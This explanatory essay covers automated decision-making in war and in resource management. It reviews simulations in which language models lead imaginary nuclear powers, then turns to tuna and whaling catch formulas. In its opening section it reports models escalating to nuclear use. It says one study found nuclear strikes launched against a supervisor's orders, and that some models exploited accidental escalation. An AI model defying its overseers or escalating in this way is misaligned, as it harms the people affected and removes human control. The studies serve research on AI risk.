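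Researchers can now test whether automated decisions would make war less likely by putting large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, in charge of imaginary countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design of the best-known early test, which Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024. Each day for 14 days, eight countries, all played by the same model, chose from 27 possible actions. The researchers ran each simulation ten times. All five models they tried escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no predictable pattern. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers. Those models are now very old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study of 12 later models had similar results, including nuclear strikes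 launched against a supervisor's orders.

Payne's nuclear games are the most detailed. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games totalling 329 turns, each as the leader of one of two nuclear powers. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more violent one, without revealing the accident to the opponent.

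News reports gave the result as 95 per cent, a figure Payne's paper uses for two findings. In 95 per cent of the games both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, and in 95 per cent at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports the first finding in its headline and quotes Payne giving the second. Both figures are consistent with the rates for individual models, which count each player separately.

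| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of all-out nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme, and simulated accidents escalated it to all-out war. In about 650 choices, no model made any of the eight concessions available. When one side took a nuclear-level step, the other reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time.

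The rules of the game explain some of these alarming results. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, a large enough lead in territory won the game, and there was no penalty for civilian deaths. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and it lost every one it played against another model. But the rules don't explain everything, because two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns without either using a nuclear weapon.

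The results with deadlines are more worrying. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the different scenarios in which they appeared. But an army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have bought it believing it was a cautious adviser.

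Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. They gave eight models, again including GPT-5.2, written scenarios on nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of answers, but the models chose to threaten it in 8 to 22 per cent.

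Part of the gap between these studies comes from what they count. Payne's games involved about 31 choices each, counting both players. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. Much of the rest of the gap is probably due to the rules, because Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation and set no winning condition.

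Their models gave restrained but inconsistent advice. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in a different order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), although some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

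The language a model reasons in can change its decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single choice in an imaginary war against an opponent that could not retaliate. In the version where the model's side was already winning, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model what language to reason in, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Touchent openly presented the setting as a game, told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians in the instructions.

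Elbaum and Panter argue that this sensitivity makes calls to restrict language models in national security premature. They repeated a simplified version of the 2024 war game with one small model, Mistral-7B, running each variation ten times. Reducing the randomness of its output almost to zero cut its average escalation score by 48 per cent. An added instruction of fewer than 50 words, telling it to think privately about ways to reduce risk, cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. But Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, and tension still rose over the game's 14 days.

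Short instructions can make a model more aggressive as well as less. A government that feels threatened will write its own instructions, so its system may be no more restrained than the people who set it up. Competition could make this worse, because an army that chose its software by win rate in games like Payne's would have picked Claude, which won two thirds of its games, over the more restrained GPT-5.2, which won half.

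A simulated crisis can show that a particular program is not reliably cautious, and a few such results are enough to refute the general claim that machines stay calm. It cannot show how likely a real war would be. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat it as a game. None of these four studies put human leaders through the same exercise either, so they do not show that people would have done better. (Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 war game between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than human experts, but it had no nuclear options.)

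### Forecasting who would win

Better forecasts could prevent wars even if the software never recommended anything. Suppose two countries want a province worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Country A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 60 from a war and will accept no less in a settlement. Country B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, so it expects 50 and will not let A have more than 50. No settlement satisfies both. If both learn that A's real chance is 55 per cent, A will accept anything above 45 and B will concede up to 65, so they can settle anywhere between those figures.

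Such false optimism is common. Renic cites research showing that governments regularly overestimate how quickly and easily they will win. Outside experts make mistakes too. In 2022, many expected Russia to defeat Ukraine within days.

The example works because both countries believe the same forecast. In practice, each would have its own software, trained partly on secrets, and would have good reasons to exaggerate the result to the other. A better forecast can also show that a war is easy to win. If A learned that its chance of winning was 90 per cent when it had assumed 50, it would demand more, and if B didn't believe the new figure, the forecast could lead to war. Better forecasts should therefore reduce hopeless attacks, but they may encourage attacks on weaker countries.

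Renic approaches the question through just-war theory, which concerns when war can be morally right. One of its principles is that a country should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success, because it would cause enormous suffering for nothing. Renic argues that someone must decide what success is before software can calculate its probability. For Ukraine, it might mean recovering Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or simply surviving as an independent country. Each has a different probability, and nobody can tell from data which is worth fighting for.

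Renic's best example is Libya. In 2011 a NATO coalition was bound to defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces, and any competent software would have predicted a quick victory. But the country then fell apart, and slave markets eventually appeared there, so a correct forecast of the military result alone would have been of little use. Renic also points to the Vietnam War, in which American leaders relied on statistics such as the number of enemy dead and badly underestimated the enemy's will to keep fighting.

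But those leaders made their errors without artificial intelligence. Human planners also count what is easy to count, and a careful official could ask the software what Libya would be like in five years as well as whether its capital would fall. Checking the answers is a harder problem. Someone who makes hundreds of weather forecasts soon learns whether it rains on 80 per cent of the days when they forecast an 80 per cent chance of rain. Major wars are too few and too different from one another for this kind of check, so a government could rely on a program for decades without discovering that it was badly calibrated.

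Another principle is that a government should avoid even limited force, such as a single missile strike or a commando raid, if it is likely to escalate into open war. Software might help by predicting how an opponent would react, and Renic mentions a proposal to combine its analysis with human empathy during a nuclear crisis. He worries about "action bias", the tendency to do something when doing nothing would be better. Goalkeepers facing a penalty, for example, usually dive even when they would do better to stay still. Repeatedly seeing military options on a screen, each with a reassuring percentage, could have a similar effect on a minister, though Renic cites no experiment showing that it does. One simple precaution would be to make the software always include waiting as an option and estimate its results too.

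### Fast systems reacting to each other

Two automated forces could start a fight that neither government wanted. The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but Schwartz and Horowitz point out that nobody could fully undo the use of even one nuclear weapon.

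The danger depends on how strongly each side responds as well as how fast. Suppose each side's software answers every attack with 10 per cent more force than it just faced. After 25 replies, the force is nearly eleven times what it was at the start. Governments have more than three weeks to talk if each reply takes a day, but less than half an hour if each takes a minute. If each reply instead used 10 per cent less force, 25 replies would shrink the fighting to about 7 per cent of its original level, and speed would be an advantage. People set these responses in advance, but neither side knows what the other has chosen.

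An error by one system can look like an attack to the other. Payne's games show how this might happen. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of them, and opponents saw only the result. Sometimes a model that had escalated by accident then tried to benefit from the impression this had made.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a simpler game to isolate the fear of being attacked first. In each round, two players, both language models, chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking while the other did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacked. Both players did better if neither attacked than if both did. Chupilkin ran 80 games under each of four sets of conditions, using four models.

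| Conditions | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, number of rounds unknown | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who know there are exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send each other messages | 42.5% |

Nearly all the wars in the first set began in the opening round. Players attacked early because they knew how many rounds there would be. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, so each player expects an attack in round ten and would rather attack in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Messages helped even though they were not binding. Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to governments, and speed played no part in the game. The results still suggest that rival systems would be safer with a way to communicate and enough time for someone to use it.

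Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically after a steep fall, and armies could build similar pauses into their software. But an exchange can impose a pause on every trader at once, while a country that paused alone might lose the battle, so the two sides would need some agreement. No automated weapons are known to have started a war by reacting to each other, and the argument that they could rests on simulations and the comparison with markets. However, armies have only recently begun to field large numbers of weapons that could react in this way, so the lack of a case is not very reassuring.

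### When war becomes cheaper

Leaders may start more wars if fewer of their own soldiers will die. Suppose a government values a victory at 10 and expects losses of 7 from a war, of which 5 represents the deaths of its soldiers. It will fight only if its chance of winning is above 70 per cent. If robots reduce the losses from soldiers' deaths to 1, total losses fall to 3 and the government will fight at anything above 30 per cent. Even software that forecast the chance of winning perfectly would not prevent this, because the government would now consider lower odds acceptable. As many people on the other side may die as before, but their deaths affect the calculation only if the government chooses to count them.

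The Libyan war offers some evidence that low risk to a country's own forces can help its government avoid a vote on war. American law limits how long a president can keep forces in hostilities without the approval of Congress. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the limit did not apply to Libya, partly because the United States had no ground troops there and faced little risk of casualties. This argument helped it avoid a vote that might have ended American involvement. The case does not show that the president would have stayed out of the war if the risk had been higher.

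The effect also varies between governments. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses, so soldiers' deaths evidently restrain some leaders much less than others. Cheap robots help defenders too, and a country that can destroy an invading army with drones is a less tempting target. Putting fewer soldiers at risk would also make some justified wars more likely, such as an intervention to stop a massacre that no government would otherwise attempt. The danger is greatest when a rich country faces an opponent that cannot hit back, because neither enemy drones nor public grief over dead soldiers will deter it.

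Remotely piloted drones already provide much of this safety, but they still need trained pilots, who have to sleep and can refuse an order. If the drones choose their own targets, a government can fight with far fewer people, so fewer people can object.

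## Catch limits set by formula

Southern bluefin tuna is a large, slow-maturing fish that sells for very high prices as sashimi, mostly in Japan. Fleets caught about 80,000 tonnes a year at the peak in the early 1960s, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025). By 2011 scientists thought that only 3 to 7 per cent of the original spawning stock remained. That October the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) adopted a formula to guide its total allowable catch, the total weight of fish its members may catch in a period. The commission has eight members, and Japan and Australia hold the largest quotas.

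Fisheries scientists call such a formula a management procedure. This one and its successor have guided quotas since 2012. They offer better evidence about delegation than a simulated war does, because scientists can measure the fish population and the governments involved have had many opportunities to disagree.

### Why governments wanted a formula

Before 2011 the commission's decision-making had broken down. The CCSBT recalls in the formula's technical specification that members disagreed about how many fish there were and how to find out, and had no agreed way of turning scientific advice into a quota. A government that wanted to catch more could therefore favour the more optimistic assessment. The catch records were also unreliable. To correct them, the CCSBT assumes in the specification that longline boats, which trail lines carrying thousands of baited hooks, caught between 1.2 and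 2.7 times what they reported in every year from 1989 to 2005.

Under a management procedure, members agree beforehand on a target, which data to use, and how scientists will analyse them. Scientists also assess the whole stock every three years, but they don't use that assessment to calculate the quota, so no member can get a larger quota by disputing it.

Members still formally set the total. CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011) requires them to base it on the formula's result "unless the Extended Commission decides otherwise" based on information that the formula leaves out. Since 2021 the rules have also let members consider data from the sashimi market and Australian tuna ranches. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American organisation that wants the formula's result to take effect automatically, fears that this invites commercial pressure. But Pew's Glen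 Holmes told Mongabay that members have so far used the formula's figure.

Members delegate this decision by habit, and the habit has been easy to keep because each new total catch limit since 2011 has been at least as high as the one before. Nobody yet knows whether they would accept a large cut as readily.

### Testing the formula on simulated fish

Scientists chose the formula by testing many candidates on simulated tuna. They first built a set of computer models of the fish and the fishery, each based on different assumptions about, for example, how fast the stock can grow. The models ranged from pessimistic to optimistic (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015, *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks*). Some of the models for the current formula include illegal and unreported catches.

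In each test, the computer produces imperfect data like a real survey's. The candidate formula turns the data into a quota, the simulated boats catch fish, the remaining fish breed, and the cycle repeats for decades. Scientists then compare how the candidates perform across all the models. The members don't have to agree on which model is correct if they can find a formula that does tolerably well in all of them.

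The final step is tuning, which means setting a formula's parameters so that it meets a chosen target with a chosen probability. The members tuned the first formula, the Bali Procedure, to give a 70 per cent chance of rebuilding the stock to 20 per cent of its original size by 2035. Its replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, also meets that goal and has a 50 per cent chance of reaching 30 per cent by the same year, meaning that the stock reaches the higher target in about half of the simulated futures. A government that thought this too risky could have asked for a 70 per cent chance, and the formula would then have allowed smaller catches. The members had to make that choice themselves, with the simulations showing how much each option would reduce catches.

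Simulation testing covers only the futures people thought of and the data they expect to have. The Bali Procedure relied on an aerial survey of young tuna. That survey stopped in 2017, so the commission needed a new formula in 2019, according to *Adaptive management for southern bluefin tuna* (Takahashi, Tsuda and Itoh, 2025).

### The Cape Town Procedure step by step

Every three years, scientists multiply the old catch limit by a number that they calculate from three kinds of data.

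Gene tagging estimates how many young fish are joining the stock. Each year a team takes a tiny tissue sample from several thousand two-year-old tuna and releases them alive. A year later it samples three-year-olds in the catch, and a laboratory looks for matching DNA. If the team tagged T fish, later sampled S fish and found R matches, there were about T × S/R fish of that age. In 2018 this gave 6,295 × 11,980/66, or 1.14 million. The typical error is about 1/√R, so the estimate is less certain when there are fewer matches. The error is 12 per cent for the 2018 estimate, which had 66 matches, and 27 per cent for the 2023 estimate of 2.62 million, the highest so far, which had 14.

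The formula averages five years of these estimates and gives more weight to years with more matches. If the average is between 1 million and 2.6 million, the estimates don't change the quota. Below 1 million, the multiplier is the average in millions raised to the power 1.5, so an average 20 per cent below that threshold cuts the quota by 28 per cent. Above 2.6 million, the multiplier is the ratio of the average to 2.6 million, raised to the power 0.25, so an average 20 per cent above that threshold raises the quota by less than 5 per cent. The designers built in caution by choosing exponents that cut the quota for a shortage of young fish much more than they raise it for an abundance.

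The second input is the number of tuna aged four or older that Japanese longline boats catch per thousand hooks. Statisticians adjust this catch rate for where and when the boats fished and express it as an index. If the index's four-year average is between 0.45 and 1.42, it has no effect on the multiplier. Above 1.42, the formula adds 0.9 × (average/1.42 − 1) to the multiplier, and below 0.45, a similar rule subtracts from it.

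Close-kin genetics is used to track the adults, which are hard to count directly. Staff collect tissue from adult tuna landed in Bali and from three-year-olds in South Australia, and geneticists search the samples for parent–offspring pairs and for half-siblings among the young fish. Each young fish has two parents, so if there were N equally fertile adults, any one of them would be its parent with probability 2/N. A lower rate of matches therefore implies more adults. By 2025 geneticists had found 119 parent–offspring pairs in about 197 million comparisons. A simple population model uses such pairs to estimate the trend in the adults' reproductive output, and the formula raises the quota if that output is growing faster than a set minimum and lowers it if not.

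If G stands for the gene-tagging multiplier, C for the contribution from catch rates and K for the one from close-kin genetics, the rule is:

new limit = old limit × (1 + C + K) × G

Hillary, Preece and Davies (2025), in *Running the Cape Town Procedure for 2025*, report the latest calculation.

| Data | No change if | Value in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene tagging | 1 to 2.6 million two-year-olds | 1.83 million | G = 1 |
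| Catch rate | index of 0.45 to 1.42 | 1.99 | C = 0.361 |
| Close-kin genetics | growth equals the minimum | slightly above the minimum | K = 0.008 |

The multiplier was 1.370, which would have raised the old limit of 20,647 tonnes by 7,634 tonnes. But no change may exceed 3,000 tonnes, so the recommended limit for 2027 to 2029 was 23,647 tonnes a year. The rules also exclude changes of less than 100 tonnes, so that governments don't have to divide up trivial amounts.

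The total catch limit was 17,647 tonnes a year from 2018 to 2020 and again from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 20,647 for 2024 to 2026. Both recent increases were the maximum the cap allows. The cap gives fleets some stability and has held catches down while the stock recovered, but it would also slow a cut. If the average number of two-year-olds fell to half a million and nothing else changed, the formula would call for a limit of about 8,400 tonnes, but the cap would allow a reduction only to 20,647. People would have to intervene to cut the limit further.

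The formula is also designed to raise the quota more slowly once the adult stock is large. When its estimate of that stock passes one and a half times the average for 2003 to 2014, the 0.9 in the catch-rate rule drops to 0.005. The same excellent catch rate would then raise the quota by 0.2 per cent instead of 36 per cent.

### Exceptional circumstances

Anyone who delegates decisions to a formula needs a way to notice when it no longer suits current conditions. The commission uses a second set of rules for this, CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure*. Each year, the commission's scientific committee checks whether the data, the fish, the fishing or the size of the catch are outside the conditions in which scientists tested the formula. If so, the committee declares exceptional circumstances and judges how serious they are.

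A declaration doesn't automatically change the quota. The committee may simply ask for more research or a new formula. If it thinks the quota is dangerously high, it treats the formula's figure as a ceiling and recommends a cut, with the size based on an urgent new assessment. The rules forbid small adjustments, or "tinkering". Without that ban, the committee could trim or add a few hundred tonnes each year and would soon face the old arguments again.

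The members caused one set of exceptional circumstances themselves. To save money, they cut the gene-tagging programme for 2025 and 2026. CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) warns that without it the commission would be operating outside its adopted procedure. Members restored the full funding in October 2025, but only for a year. (A later section considers what control of the data means for power.)

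The catch rates are a harder problem. Japanese boats now fish in fewer places and months, so statisticians have to estimate what they would have caught at other places and times. *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2025) found that these estimates were high for unfished areas from 2022 to 2024. Crews may also have begun keeping more small fish as their quotas grew. The catch-rate index for 2024 was the highest since the series began in 1969 and was at the edge of the range scientists had tested.

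In 2026 the committee concluded that the high estimate for 2025 did count as exceptional. It still kept its advice of 23,647 tonnes, judging the risk to the stock to be low because the trend was upward. The commission adopted that figure in October.

That reasoning is a little circular, because it relies on the upward trend that is in doubt. Nearly all of the proposed increase came from catch rates. Without them, the formula would have added only about 170 tonnes. But because of the cap, the formula would still have recommended the full 3,000 tonnes if the four-year average had been about 18 per cent lower, at 1.64 instead of 1.99. The committee also had gene tagging and close-kin data, neither of which pointed to a decline, and the full stock assessment of 2026, which was encouraging.

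The tuna scientists, unlike the officer with a target list, had written down beforehand what would count as a warning and had to explain publicly why they let the result stand.

### Did the formula save the tuna?

The 2026 assessment puts the stock at 28 per cent of its unfished reproductive output, with a range of 21 to 37 per cent. Reproductive output measures how much all the adults together contribute to breeding, with more weight given to older fish. The estimate was 23 per cent in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2020. The CCSBT now expects to reach its 30 per cent target by 2028, seven years early.

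The formula did not start the recovery, because on the same measure the stock reached its low of 10 per cent in 2009, and the formula's first quota applied in 2012. In 2009 members agreed by ordinary negotiation to cut the total catch limit by about a fifth, to 9,449 tonnes for 2010 and 2011. The commission's history of the Bali Procedure gives a starting point of 5 per cent in 2010, which makes the rise look steeper, but that figure comes from an older measure of spawning fish.

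An earlier fall in unreported catches may have helped even more. The correction for these catches puts the real longline catch at 1.69 times the reported one in 2005 and equal to it in 2006. If that is right, the real catch would have fallen by about 40 per cent even if the reported figure had stayed the same. No formula produced this drop, which followed the discovery that boats had been taking far more than they reported.

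A natural rise in the number of young fish also helped. Very few joined the stock in the early 2000s, and numbers have since been well above those levels. The species also grows slowly, which limits what the formula could have done by 2020. A ten-year-old tuna in that year had hatched before the Bali Procedure existed, so the formula could have helped it survive but could not have affected how many fish hatched in its year.

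The formula controlled how quickly catches rose again. The total catch limit has grown two and a half times since 2011, while the stock has continued to recover. Without the formula, members might have raised quotas faster, because fishing companies could see more fish and had years of restrictions to make up for. They might also have deadlocked and left the limit at 9,449 tonnes, in which case the tuna would probably have recovered sooner and the fleets would have earned less.

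Pacific bluefin, a related species, shows that a stock can recover without such a formula. Countries negotiated tighter catch limits for it from 2015. *爆量多到困擾！太平洋黑鮪資源強勢復甦 各國同意放寬漁獲25％*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, reported that the stock grew from about 12,000 tonnes in 2010 to 144,000 in 2022. Pacific bluefin mature younger than southern bluefin, so the two recoveries aren't directly comparable, but low catches seem to matter more than how governments decide on them. Quotas alone don't guarantee that a stock will recover. Australia, Japan and New Zealand had limited their southern bluefin catches since 1985, and the stock still fell to its 2009 low.

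Hillary and colleagues offered the formula in 2015 as an alternative to closing the fishery, and it has clearly worked as one. Whether 28 per cent is a success is disputed. Spencer Roberts, a doctoral student in marine ecology at the University of Miami, told Mongabay that 70 per cent depletion was "a sad conservation goal". No one can settle this dispute from the data, because it is about how many tuna people ought to leave in the sea.

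### The total and the shares

Supporters of delegation expect a fixed rule to leave people less to fight over. The southern bluefin formula does this only in part, because it sets the total catch but leaves the members to divide it among themselves.

Under the rules in force in 2025, each member received a fixed percentage of the total allowable catch. CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) lists 35.6 per cent each for Japan and Australia, and 5.8 per cent for Indonesia. Indonesia's basic share of the old total was 1,193 tonnes, which temporary additions raised to 1,336. The tuna spawn in Indonesian waters, and at the October 2025 meeting in Bali, the country asked for at least 3,000 tonnes, or 15 per cent of the future total. Its minister argued that the existing system was unfair to developing countries.

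Japan replied that shares should depend mainly on each member's past contribution to managing the stock and on long-standing negotiations. Other members pointed out that Indonesia had exceeded its quota and was still making up for the excess. The meeting left the shares unchanged, and Indonesia said it would be "evaluating its participation" in the commission. Indonesia had also raised the issue the year before, in its *Paper on Revising TAC Allocation of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (2024).

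A growing total should make such demands easier to meet, because one country can gain without another losing. But Indonesia's request for 15 per cent of the new total came to about 3,550 tonnes, some 2,350 more than its basic share. That would have used nearly four fifths of the 3,000-tonne increase and left 650 tonnes for the other seven members. In October 2026 members agreed on new allocations for 2027 to 2029 and amended the rule on shares. They reached that agreement by bargaining, whereas they adopted the total on the scientists' advice.

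The two questions are partly linked. Australian purse seiners, which surround shoals with nets, catch young tuna, whereas Indonesian boats have traditionally fished the spawning ground. Moving 1,000 tonnes of catch from one country to the other would change which fish are caught, and scientists had tested the formula on a particular mix of catches. In 2026 the scientific committee therefore had to consider whether changing the countries' shares would affect its advice.

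An argument about shares nearly stopped countries from adopting a formula for Pacific bluefin in 2026. Japan proposed a system that would calculate quotas automatically from the state of the stock. Countries came close to agreement in Nagasaki in July, but Mexico objected at the last moment and asked to renegotiate the balance between the eastern and western Pacific. A Japanese official said he was strongly angered by the unreasonable conduct of "one country". Japan then sent a deputy minister to Mexico, and the parties reached a deal online on 18 August.

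Jiji Press' *Le quota de pêche du thon rouge du Pacifique va augmenter* reports that the western limit for large fish will rise by 25 per cent, from 11,869 to 14,836 tonnes a year, while the western limit for small fish will fall by 6 per cent. The eastern limit, which covers Mexico's fishing grounds, will rise by 2 per cent, from 7,581 to 7,740 tonnes, which helps explain Mexico's reluctance. The method will stay the same for six years, with a review every two. At each of the two reviews, 1 per cent of the western quota, or about 200 tonnes at present levels, will move east. The negotiators therefore used the rule itself to address a small part of the dispute over shares.

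They still had to divide the western quota. In November South Korea demanded a new split, while Japan wanted to keep the existing proportions. Fishnews' *Страны — добытчики тунца пришли к компромиссу* (2026) describes the compromise of 20 November. Japan and Taiwan each received the standard 25 per cent increase for large fish. South Korea's quota rose from 501 to 880 tonnes, about 250 more than the standard increase would have given it, and the extra came from quota left unused in 2025. In Vanuatu in early December, the regional commission confirmed Japan's figure.

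The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that formulas reduce conflict. A formula can stop countries arguing over the size of the total catch, which helps a good deal where disagreement about the science once paralysed a commission. It doesn't make countries want fewer fish, and it may even make a share more valuable, because a government can expect the catch from that share to keep growing if the stock does.

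### A trained system that shares things out

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested on a small scale whether a machine could also settle the shares. Groups of four people, who could not talk to one another, played an online game with a common pool of 200 units. In each round a manager handed out units from the pool, and each player chose how many to keep and how many to return. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, up to the pool's limit of 200. If the players kept too much, the pool emptied and the game ended. A full game lasted 40 rounds, though players didn't know this.

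The first experiment had 640 players, and the researchers compared three simple rules with a trained system.

- Equal shares encouraged people to keep everything and rely on the others. Only 5 per cent of these games reached the end.
- When shares were proportional to what each player had just returned, 60 per cent of games reached the end, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing afterwards, and so had nothing to return.
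- An even mixture of these rules kept 30 per cent of games going.
- The trained system kept 65 per cent of games going, more than half of them with all four players. Players took home about 150 per cent more than under proportional shares, and the gains were more equal.

To train this system, the researchers built virtual players that imitated people from earlier games, then used reinforcement learning with the players' total takings as the reward. The system learned to be strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. If players kept too much, it usually cut them off for one to five rounds and then brought them back with a larger offer, which gave them a chance to cooperate again.

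The researchers could describe this behaviour but found the system's full policy hard to explain, so they wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule moved from proportional towards equal shares as the pool filled. The weight on equal shares was (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool. This weight is about 10 per cent at 180 units and 80 per cent at 198, so equal shares dominate only when the pool is nearly full.

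The preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) reports that, in the second experiment, the simple rule produced about as much for the players as the trained system did and shared it more equally. In the third, a retrained system earned more in total than the rule but again shared it less equally. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The researchers conclude that machine learning can help by "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers".

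This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use learning systems to discover rules that people can read, debate and adopt. It is much weaker evidence about tuna, because the manager in the game always knew exactly how much was in the pool and could cut people off at will. Indonesia can leave the commission and keep fishing, and its delegates answer to an industry at home. The researchers also chose total takings as the goal, whereas Indonesia and Japan disagree about what a fair division would reward.

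### An algorithm the whaling commission never used

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) accepted a catch formula nearly two decades before the tuna commission did, but has never used it to set a commercial quota. In 1982 it voted to set commercial catch limits at zero, starting in the mid-1980s. Its members said they did this mainly because they lacked a sound scientific basis for safe limits. Its scientists then spent six years developing the formula, called the Catch Limit Algorithm.

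*Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, a 2019 paper by Japan's RMP Team, explains how the algorithm works. It uses past catches and estimates of whale numbers from sighting surveys, but not catch rates, which had proved a poor guide to whale numbers. If a population is below 54 per cent of its carrying capacity, the number its habitat can support, the limit is zero. A whale population as depleted as southern bluefin tuna would therefore be closed to hunting.

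The scientists offered three tuning levels, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.72. Each is the median size of the simulated whale population after 100 years, as a share of carrying capacity. A higher level leaves more whales in the sea and allows smaller catches. The scientists considered all three acceptably cautious, so the choice depended on how to weigh larger whale populations against larger catches, and the commission chose 0.72.

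The IWC accepted the wider procedure containing the algorithm in 1994, but recorded in its report for 1998 that the zero limits "remained unchanged". Members wanted an inspection system before any hunting resumed, and they never agreed on one. Many governments also opposed commercial whaling at any level, so a method for calculating how many whales could safely be killed did little to resolve the disagreement.

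Countries that do hunt whales have used the commission's algorithm but chosen their own tuning. Norway was not bound by the moratorium because it had formally objected, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. According to the country's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, Norway first set quotas with tuning close to the commission's 0.72 and later settled on 0.60, which allows larger catches. Japan left the commission in 2019 and also used 0.60, with Norwegian computer code. Its first calculations allowed catches of 174 sei whales, 187 Bryde's whales and 180 minke whales. NAMMCO (2017), a body for managing North Atlantic marine mammals, applied the same level to minke whales around Iceland.

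Each of these governments uses the commission's method but has replaced the commission's tuning, which reflects how many whales people want to leave, with its own. Southern bluefin members cannot do this individually because they share one calculation and one total catch limit.

The formula hasn't recently limited Norway's hunt. The basic quota for the main north-east Atlantic area is 664 minke whales a year, and hunters can carry unused quota forward. They killed 581 in 2022, 507 in 2023 and 415 in 2024, and the permitted number rose to 1,153 for 2025.

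## Machines that act on wildlife and land by themselves

The formula that sets tuna catch limits produces one number every three years, and governments have months to examine it before any boat sails. Two other conservation systems respond to individual animals. One sprays poison on cats in the desert when nobody is there, and the other stops wind turbines when an eagle approaches. A third system sends rangers to look for snares. All three are more like automated weapons than the tuna formula is, but scientists have published the errors these systems make, while armies almost never publish the errors of their weapons.

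### A robot for the reef

Crown-of-thorns starfish eat coral. *The CSIRO Crown-of-Thorn Starfish Detection Dataset* (2021) describes them as hat-sized, covered in poisonous spines and native to the reefs. Their numbers can surge to thousands on a single reef, and the Great Barrier Reef, which is also under stress from other causes, no longer recovers as it used to. Divers kill the starfish by injecting them, and COTSbot, a robot submarine, has an arm for doing the same.

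There is little evidence of how well the robot works. Abbasi, MahmoudZadeh and Yazdani (2021), in *A Cooperative Dynamic Task Assignment Framework for COTSBot AUVs*, worked out how a fleet of such robots could divide clusters of starfish among themselves, and tested the method in simulation. Simulation can show whether a fleet would reach more starfish in a given time, but only trials at sea can show how often a real arm hits a starfish, misses it or injects something else. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Real-time Edge-AI System for Reef Surveys*, built a detector that runs on equipment carried during a survey, but it only points out starfish to human experts and does not kill them.

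Because the starfish is native, the control programme aims to keep its numbers sustainable rather than eradicate it. Even a robot that made no mistakes would kill too many if it killed every starfish it found. Somebody has to choose the density at which it stops, much as the whaling commission had to choose a tuning level.

### Poison for feral cats

Feral cats have contributed to most of the 30 native mammal extinctions in Australia since European settlement. They are hard to poison because they prefer live prey to bait. Felixer is a box that stands beside a track or fence and squirts poisoned gel onto passing cats, which swallow the poison when they lick their fur.

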